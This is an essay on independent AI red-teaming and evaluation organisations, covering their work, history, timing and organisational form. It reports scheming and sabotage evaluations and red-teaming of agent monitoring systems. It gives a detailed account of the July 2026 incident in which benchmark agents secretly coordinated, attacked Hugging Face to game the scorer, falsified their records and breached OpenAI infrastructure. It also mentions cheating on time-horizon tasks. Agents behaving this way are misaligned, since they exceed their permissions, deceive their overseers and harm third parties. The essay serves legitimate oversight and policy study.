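# Building independent organisations able to red-team dangerous AI systems before they are needed

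## What external red-teaming organisations do and who they are

An external red-teaming organisation attacks and tests an AI company's systems from outside the company to find out whether they could cause catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or damage on that scale. It has its own staff and makes its own judgements. It usually tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models before release. External organisations repeat some of those tests, run others that the companies have not thought of, and increasingly check the companies' claims about their precautions.

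### Red teaming, evaluation and audit

The term "red team" comes from American war games, in which a "blue team" fought an enemy "red team". People in computer security adopted it for skilled hackers who, with the owner's permission, use an attacker's methods to try to break into a network. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces this history and notes that the meaning has blurred in AI, where many people picture testers coaxing a chatbot into producing what it should refuse. The testers receive a description of the forbidden behaviour, try one prompt after another, and change strategy when one fails. Used strictly, red teaming means attacking or probing a system as an adversary would, to find failures before they do harm.

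Evaluation is a broader term than red-teaming. It covers any structured test of what a system can do or tends to do, with or without an adversary. Most evaluations give the model a series of questions or tasks and score the results. People in the field often use the two terms interchangeably, which makes results hard to interpret. Someone measuring capability tries to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, while a red-teamer looks for its worst behaviour. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is very little evidence of safety, because a better attacker might have succeeded. CSET therefore warns against treating "we will red-team this model" as a promise that the model will be safe.

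*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as an outsider checking whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and also assessing the developer's systems and conduct against a standard. Both tasks require access to records, systems and staff that the public doesn't have.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, approached Claude Opus 4.6 in all three ways, so its work on the model, which Anthropic released in February 2026, illustrates the difference. METR evaluated the model on a set of software tasks and estimated its "time horizon" at just under twelve hours, meaning that the model completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person about that long. The time horizon doesn't measure whether Anthropic would notice the model misbehaving. To help test that, a METR staff member spent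 three weeks red-teaming part of the monitoring and security systems that Anthropic uses for AI agents working inside the company. METR reported in March 2026 that the exercise had found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise targeted those systems rather than Opus 4.6 itself, but how dangerous a model is inside a company depends on both.

The third examination was a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other materials. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and promised to publish a new opinion if the public text changed in ways that mattered. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) sets out Anthropic's case, describes the redactions, and assesses whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. METR thought the evidence was generally clear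 but that more analysis would help in places.

This falls just short of an audit. METR said that in a similar review of the earlier Claude Opus 4, it had to assume Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process. A full auditor would check those answers against the company's own records. As of January 2026 that seldom happened, partly, according to Brundage and colleagues, because companies' claims were mostly too vague to verify.

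### The catastrophes they test for

Most outside testing with privileged access concerns biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and loss of control over the AI system itself.

The simplest test for biological or chemical danger is a written exam. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, asks models questions that range from general biology to practical troubleshooting with agents that could become weapons, and scores the answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for two versions of an OpenAI model from June 2026: the launch candidate and a "railfree" copy that does not refuse dangerous requests. Testers need the second copy because a refusal reflects the model's safeguards and hides what it knows. Even a very high score doesn't show how much the model would help someone working in a real laboratory.

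To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, testers give it a computer system to break into and record how far it gets without help. They are looking for abilities like those that define the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general aim.

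Loss of control is harder to test for. It means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. A typical test gives the model an opportunity to deceive its overseers or disable a safeguard, and examines what it does and how it reasons. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, specialises in one version of this problem, called scheming. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) defines scheming as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals while concealing its intentions or abilities from its developers.

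METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* treats a model's behaviour in staged scenarios as only part of the evidence. METR also wants assessors to study incidents inside the developer and to ask whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse. They should work out whether the company's internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI.

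External red-teaming organisations also measure autonomy, since a model that can manage long tasks alone has more scope to go wrong unobserved. These measurements have become sensitive to how attempts are scored. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it classed many of the model's attempts as cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its own test. METR (2026) acknowledged that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

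### Why anyone wants outsiders

Frontier developers employ large and skilled testing teams, so it is fair to ask what a small outside body could add.

Conflict of interest is one reason to use external testers. The same company decides how fast to ship a model and how much safety is enough, and Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The American aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management. The parallel is loose because Boeing's staff exercised a regulator's authority, whereas an AI company's testers only work for the company, which if anything makes the testers'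 position weaker.

Even a perfectly honest developer could not prove to outsiders that it had tested thoroughly for scheming, because the evidence would lie in training data and internal records that it cannot publish. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can read the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason, noting that some of what the company knows would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

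A METR report of November 2026 shows how far external scrutiny can go. Anthropic let METR study internal data and interview staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year before. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check.

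The remaining arguments for external red-teaming are about knowledge. SecureBio, for example, has biological expertise that a software company has limited reason to maintain in depth. Skill at detecting scheming does not help sell products either, and Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators concentrate that skill in one place and spread the effort across several developers. This works only if several developers give them access. With that access, evaluators can also compare companies and share good practice between them, which no internal team can do.

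Outsiders, however, know less than developers about the systems they test. Apollo Research admits that developers have far more context on their own training runs than any third party could build up. Outsiders are also short of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but got four. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, at least twenty are often necessary. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, told NPR how difficult it is to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test, a problem that internal testers share.

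These objections weaken the argument from expertise more than the argument from conflict of interest. If expertise were all a developer lacked, it could hire consultants who report to it in private. Apollo Research makes a useful distinction between faults that threaten the product, which the developer has every reason to find and is better placed to find, and faults that the developer has little commercial reason to look for, which are the ones that make outsiders worth having. There is also some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American government institutes with finding safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed.

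### How the field began

The idea of external red-teaming is older than any of the present organisations. In April 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and several dozen co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how outsiders might verify what AI developers say about their systems. The report proposed third-party auditing and red-team exercises, among other measures.

METR, the first notable specialist evaluator, began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The team counted 2023 as its first full year of operation. It announced that September that it would separate from the center, and became an independent nonprofit called METR on 4 December. By then it had examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and outsiders had begun to call it an auditor.

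METR rejected the description, saying that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It called the work informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. It worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release, and it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. It said its priority was the science of evaluation, with protocols that a government, a company or another third party could use. When a company announces that outsiders have tested a model, the announcement alone does not establish whether the work was an audit, whether the testers had enough access, whether they could or must disclose their findings, or whether those findings were expected to affect the release.

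Governments entered the field at about the same time. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023, and the United States followed with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An international network of such institutes formed in 2024, partly to run joint tests. Private evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the standard behind SecureBio's twenty days, in December 2025. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting outside evaluators in their offices.

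### The organisations today

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field had a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the dedicated bodies together employed perhaps a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the British institute more than 100 technical staff.

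External red-teaming organisations differ in what they examine more than their shared label suggests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four that the company admitted in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for models that try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an assessment of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture bad behaviour. METR looks at alignment and monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire is therefore closer to a technical partner than an inspector, although it too will publish its findings.

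Anthropic's evaluators include METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the Accenture partnership, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). SecureBio has a narrower role. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

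| Type | Organisation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Research organisation | METR | How long a task a model can complete alone; loss-of-control risk; developers' risk reports and monitoring systems |
| Research organisation | Apollo Research | Scheming: whether a model works covertly against its developers or their controls |
| Research organisation | Transluce | Whether a developer's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by unintended means) |
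| Research organisation | SecureBio | Biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting; safeguards against biological misuse |
| Research organisation | Redwood Research | Loss of control; with METR, weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents |
| Company | Irregular | Cyberattack capability, as in its work on OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Company | Goodfire | Models during training, for faults and misalignment |
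| Consultancy | Faculty (Accenture) | Models, by evaluation and red teaming; their alignment; their safeguards |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, for cyber, chemical and biological danger; strength of safeguards |
| Government | US CAISI | Models before release, for national-security risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons |

Other organisations, including FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, specialise in breaking the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Outside evaluation still has large gaps. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Google DeepMind rarely named its evaluators and Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. They knew of no third party that had tested a Chinese model before its release, and of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier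 company's safety culture.

A new organisation that wants to fill one of these gaps needs people, money, independence, access, and tests that work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* summarises Anthropic's own list of what an evaluator must have as expertise, independence, access and the freedom to publish. Money is not among those requirements, and working tests are covered only as part of expertise, because evaluators must understand how an evaluation can go wrong. Access is the only one of the five needs that a developer has to grant. According to Apollo Research, evaluators cannot become expert in examining training runs without seeing some, but developers hesitate to show theirs to people who are not yet expert.

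## How early the work has to start

The case for building a red-teaming organisation before anyone needs one rests on three premises.

1. A competent team takes years to form.
2. AI systems become much more capable in less time than that.
3. A team that forms only after a disaster arrives too late.

If all three premises are true, anyone who wants a competent team in a crisis has to start building it years before, when the danger may still look remote. The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is a little less certain than it sounds.

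### How long a team takes to form

METR is the obvious example because it started early and has published the dates of its work. METR's *Updates*, a list of its announcements, indicates that 2023 was the team's first full year, so it must have started by 2022. It became independent in December 2023, and 29 months later, on 19 May 2026, it published its first risk report across four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

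METR spent only part of those months preparing for the report. Its own list of assessments shows none between the tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and a test of GPT-4o in August 2024. The list then includes assessments of a series of single models and, in October 2025, a review of a developer's own risk analysis. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) presents risk assessment as a new line of work that grew out of this older testing, particularly the evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. By the following spring, METR had resources that a team in its first year would mostly have lacked. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, eight open-ended challenge tasks, and the results of the three weeks a staff member had spent inside Anthropic.

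Some of the delay came from arranging the assessments, though, and had nothing to do with skill. METR could not assess the four companies until they agreed to it. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the process had no established template, and staff at each company put substantial effort into working one out. A second organisation could copy that template.

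This is only one case, but it suggests that a capable group can run a first test on a model within about a year and needs two or three years before it can assess a whole company. The argument for starting before the need arises therefore holds for assessing companies, which is the harder job.

### How far AI gets in the meantime

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how fast AI is improving. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart. METR updated the chart in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but adequate as a starting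 point.

Suppose that a founder starts in December 2026, when the best models have a time horizon of one week, and that the new organisation needs 29 months to reach the point METR reached in May 2026. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, after *m* months it is 2^(*m*/*d*) weeks. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles three times in one year, to 8 weeks, and six times in two years, to 64 weeks. The table also shows the faster recent rate and the seven-month doubling time from METR's original research on time horizons.

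| Doubling time | December 2027 | December 2028 | May 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 weeks | 102 weeks | 266 weeks |
| 4 months | 8 weeks | 64 weeks | 152 weeks |
| 7 months | 3 weeks | 11 weeks | 18 weeks |

By the time the organisation is ready, the tasks are about 150 times as long as at the start, or 18 times if growth falls back to the slowest rate. So the claim that AI outpaces team-building holds even if the estimated doubling time is far off.

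The larger figures in the table are arithmetic, not forecasts of what AI will do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure. The time horizon also comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

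Work inside companies is messier than a test suite, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI can complete only much shorter tasks there than METR's chart implies. He adds that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his first claim, since in October the company's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

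OpenAI's figures are less reassuring about the speed of progress. Between March and October, success on those tasks rose from 23% to 46%, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could manage at that modest level of reliability more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as the rate in the bottom row of the table.

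The trend could also err in the other direction. METR's estimate that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed came with a wide margin. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow things down. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.)

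None of these rates predicts when AI systems will become dangerous. Task length doesn't measure whether a model would do harm or what a thousand copies of it could do together, and the second omission turned out to matter in July 2026.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Early that month OpenAI started running tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. By 11 July hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

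OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), give the fullest account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Press accounts describe the team differently, but they are compatible. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the team as three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, and calls the result METR's report. Mother Jones counts two METR staff members and one researcher from another nonprofit. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were on METR's staff. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist, as Wijk and colleagues state in the version on Redwood's site, and did this work on contract to METR.

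The investigators had planned two days in OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and the extra visits changed the result. OpenAI first supplied about 80 selected transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and then about 200 more. On the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to trace the senders. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could link only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators could link 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set. They learned only on this third visit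 that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

Three people could not read all this in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The team delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could but, according to Wijk and colleagues, had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

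Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis's main fault was being "very credulous", as the attacking agents' reasoning often swayed it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and the team could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. Still, the investigators thought the job would have been completely infeasible without AI help in the time they had.

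The team found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could get a pass on impossible tasks. The agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own task. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached the results the agents reached together, however long it ran. A time horizon measured on one agent at a time doesn't capture what agents can achieve as a group. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records,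 all of them small trials as far as the team could tell.

Much remained unknown, partly because the agreement with OpenAI covered only seven questions. The investigators did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and events after 13 July, when agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The team could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had locked it away, and could not rule out falsifications in the records too subtle to notice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

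METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000, as its standing policy allows. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but say that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such terms and wanted a neutral body with the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has.

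### Too late for what?

The team was certainly too late to prevent the attack. Less than three days passed between the first message on the agents' main message board and one of the agents running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. No outside team would have arrived in that time, however long it had existed. An early warning had not been enough either. In May, after a study in which OpenAI took part, METR had concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It expected these to become much harder to stop within months.

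The team was in time to find out what had happened, and I doubt that a new one would have been. METR had published its list of questions for such an investigation on 28 July, the day before the agreement, and six of the seven agreed questions closely resemble questions on that list. It already had a policy on payment and a standard way of telling readers whether redactions had removed anything important. A group that formed in response to the attack would have had to settle all this while the evidence deteriorated. For example, by the time OpenAI copied the message store on 20 July, agents had obtained credentials that probably let them alter the messages.

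A team formed after a disaster is too late to prevent it and probably too late to examine it well. That is reason enough to form the team beforehand. Even a good examination only helps if the disaster leaves someone able to learn from it. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

Demand for outside assessors can also rise suddenly without a new disaster. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive promised them "employee-like access". The four assessors the company named in November were all established organisations.

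### The case for waiting

A funder might still prefer to wait until the danger is clearer and then hire people with the right skills for it. Testing methods go out of date quickly, and a team hired today may have the wrong skills for the dangers of 2029.

According to METR, by November 2025 frontier models could complete many of the tasks used to measure its original time horizon, most of which take a person eight hours or less. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes the same problem in cybersecurity, where many models score so highly on routine tests that the scores are no longer very informative.

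The timing of tests has also shifted. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. An organisation that in 2023 had prepared only to test finished models before release would be testing too late to prevent that harm.

METR started by evaluating finished models, and its assessments of whole companies grew out of that work. Arguably the most valuable step in the Hugging Face investigation was checking whether the transcripts were complete, which took an investigator's suspicion of a dataset someone else had selected rather than any particular benchmark. People acquire that kind of judgement by testing systems, including ones that are soon obsolete. An organisation that starts late can't yet buy software that supplies it, judging by the credulous analysis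 agents and the AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff rejected.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much of what a team learns in its early years stays useful later. Waiting is right if almost none of it does. If a good part does, waiting a year saves that year's budget but delays readiness by a year. If Naam is right that progress in real work will be slow, a founder who starts early will have paid some salaries sooner than necessary, to people who could have been doing something else. That is a real loss, but it is easier to recover from than being two years away from a working team when one is needed.

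### What to buy early

The case for waiting does affect what the early money should buy. It should go first to staff, because their judgement carries over from one method to the next. METR says that in the first half of 2026 it moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs and hired an experienced chief operating officer.

Companies' trust in an evaluator takes longer to build than a test, and it lasts longer. In its four-company study, METR let any company withdraw without public notice and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This kind of discretion can earn companies' trust, but it may also make the public trust the evaluator less.

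Contracts stay useful because an organisation can reuse their terms in new cases. METR reused the statement on redactions from its May report almost word for word in its August investigation. Secure facilities also last, but they need constant upkeep. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

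Software for running tests tends to last longer than the tests. Hawk, METR's open-source platform for large-scale evaluations, has users outside METR, including at least one government unit. A founder should budget to replace a set of test tasks every year or so, and should care less about the current set than about whether the people who wrote it will still be there to write the next one.

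## Choosing the form of the organisation

People who can write new tests need an employer that can pay and protect them. A founder can set up a nonprofit, a company or a university group, persuade a government to open an institute, form a consortium, or build the team inside a large audit or consulting firm. The choice determines who can own the organisation, how it can reward its staff and whether a government will share secrets with it. It has less influence on the freedom to publish, because a developer can ask a nonprofit to accept the same contractual limits on publishing as a consultancy.

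### How the forms compare

The judgements in this table are rough, and a well-drafted contract can improve on several of them.

| Form | Freedom to publish | Pay | Classified material | Change of government | Dependence on developers' business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Depends on the contract | Salary, no shares | Little, except under a government contract | Fairly safe if private donors fund it | Low if developers do not pay |
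| Company | Depends on the contract and the owners' nerve | Salary and shares | Little, except under a government contract | Fairly safe | High if developers are the main customers |
| Government institute | Subject to secrecy and to ministers | Depends on public budgets | Best | Very exposed | None, though it needs their cooperation |
| Large audit or consulting firm | Depends on the contract | High | Good if the firm already does defence work | Exposed if it relies on public contracts | Small share of income, but often other business with them |
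| University group or consortium | Strong by custom, but a contract can limit it | University or members' pay scales | Rare | Exposed if public grants pay | Usually low |

Government institutes are best suited to run tests that require classified information. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) credits them with information security, independence from developers and access to classified material. Some people in private industry can get security clearances, but large-scale work on classified material is difficult there and, for the most sensitive material, impossible.

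Political decisions at home and abroad can limit an institute's ability to test models. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that falling public spending could reduce such institutes' funding, and that a field relying on them alone would have a single point of failure.

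A nonprofit has no shareholders who gain when a developer likes a report. It also can't offer shares, so it must compete for staff on salary and purpose. Nonprofit status doesn't by itself stop a developer from editing what the organisation publishes. METR took no payment for assessing Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary before METR approved the final wording.

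A company can give its staff shares and raise money from investors. Thurnherr and colleagues think that startups are more willing than government agencies to bet on unproven methods, and that private firms often attract specialists for this reason. But a firm that needs repeat orders from the developers it examines has an incentive to please them. According to an article in Fortune (2026), a bill called the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Such a law would make demand steadier, but firms would still compete to please developers if developers still chose their own examiners.

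Large firms already have staff, money and clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A firm of this size can survive losing one developer as a client, but it may also have a department that earns its revenue from that developer's models.

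University groups suit work that several teams should repeat. Thurnherr and colleagues list replication and room for experiment among the benefits of grants to outside researchers, and weaker quality control among the drawbacks. Academic timetables are poorly suited to tests that must be finished in the few days before a launch. A consortium can bring in help at short notice and can be as simple as one contract. For example, METR borrowed Redwood Research's chief scientist for the Hugging Face investigation, and neither organisation had to change its form.

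*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on a discussion forum, recommends nonprofits that draw money from developers, governments and donors, can survive losing any one funder, and have no developer on the board. Whether developers should pay at all is a separate question, but the rest of the recommendation is a sensible default for a founder who doesn't need classified material or investors' capital.

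### Matching the form to the test

A founder who already knows which tests the organisation will build can be more precise. Thurnherr and colleagues propose a sorting process for deciding who should develop a given test. They announce nine criteria in their abstract but number eight in the list itself, which amount to these questions:

1. How rare is the subject knowledge, for example of virology?
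2. Does the work need classified information?
3. How soon could the harm come, and does an adequate test already exist?
4. How important is it that whoever builds the test really wants to prevent the harm?
5. How much access to the model does the work need?
6. How much will it cost?
7. How much technical skill does the method need, for example in studying a model's inner workings?
8. Could a public body check that the finished test works?

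The first step is to identify everyone who could build the test, and the second is to pick the most suitable of them. That choice depends on who would be quickest and who is independent enough, given how bad the harm would be. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, it also depends on whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work.

One example from Thurnherr and colleagues is a test of whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon by supplying information that is already public. The test is a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task that could be useful for misuse. It requires biologists, but no classified information and not much technical skill. It also doesn't require extensive access to the model, unless the developer plans to release the model openly. Thurnherr and colleagues assume that the study would be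 fairly cheap, which seems more plausible for a written exercise than for one in a real laboratory. On these criteria, a government institute, a specialist nonprofit, a company or the developer itself could build the test, as could a general consultancy once it had hired the biologists.

The developer is less suited to the second step, because it has a conflict of interest and most of the harm would fall on other people. Few people can build biosecurity tests well, and a model could help a weapon-maker in many uncertain ways, so several teams trying different approaches are better than one. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies fund several third parties. They would also consider requiring developers to build tests, but only tests that others can verify.

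The answer changes if the testers need to find out whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. They would attack the model with nearly full access to its internals, and they might need classified information to judge its responses. Most private bodies lack that access, and Thurnherr and colleagues assign the work to government institutes.

A founder who wants to work on biological weapons risks therefore doesn't have to choose a government institute. A nonprofit like SecureBio can do the unclassified work, which Thurnherr and colleagues consider a large part of the total, and can contract with an institute for the classified work. The institute has to coordinate with the nonprofit but keeps control of the secrets.

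The paper's fifteen authors included people from Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British institute, all of which stood to gain from public money for evaluation. But readers can check their reasoning, and they assign the most sensitive work to governments rather than private bodies. The paper is about who should develop tests, which is a separate job from running them and interpreting the results, although whoever interprets a result may need to know a lot about how the test was made.

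### Rules that protect independence

Every form leaves room for conflicts of interest, so a new organisation needs written rules from the start. SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* is a good model because it is short and SecureBio applies it to every assessment. It expands on AEF-1, the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, which SecureBio helped to write. A founder could adapt its main points on independence as follows:

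- Every public report states whether the organisation received money for the assessment.
- The organisation refuses any funding that depends on the results.
- No AI developer controls the organisation's work, through its finances or its management.
- Reports disclose any other conflict that bears on the assessment.
- The organisation chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its own reports.
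- A developer may see a report early and point out confidential business information, but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable.
- The organisation publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its opinion.

SecureBio accepts money from some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment. When disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

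The rule against control needs to cover more than owning a share in the assessor or holding a seat on its board. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which OpenAI staff the team may speak to.

A founder also has to add rules on shareholdings and on staff who move between the organisation and developers, because the principles leave these to SecureBio's separate conflicts policy. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found several loopholes in AEF-1. One question in the standard is whether any evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, so someone who left the developer a month ago, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

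Some of Bak-Coleman's examples are real. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR had apparently told its readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't cover them. He also cites a former OpenAI employee who contributed to METR's four-company report, and a former OpenAI consultant who co-wrote a Transluce report on GPT-4o. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, but readers should still have the information. Scientific journals routinely ask for it. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

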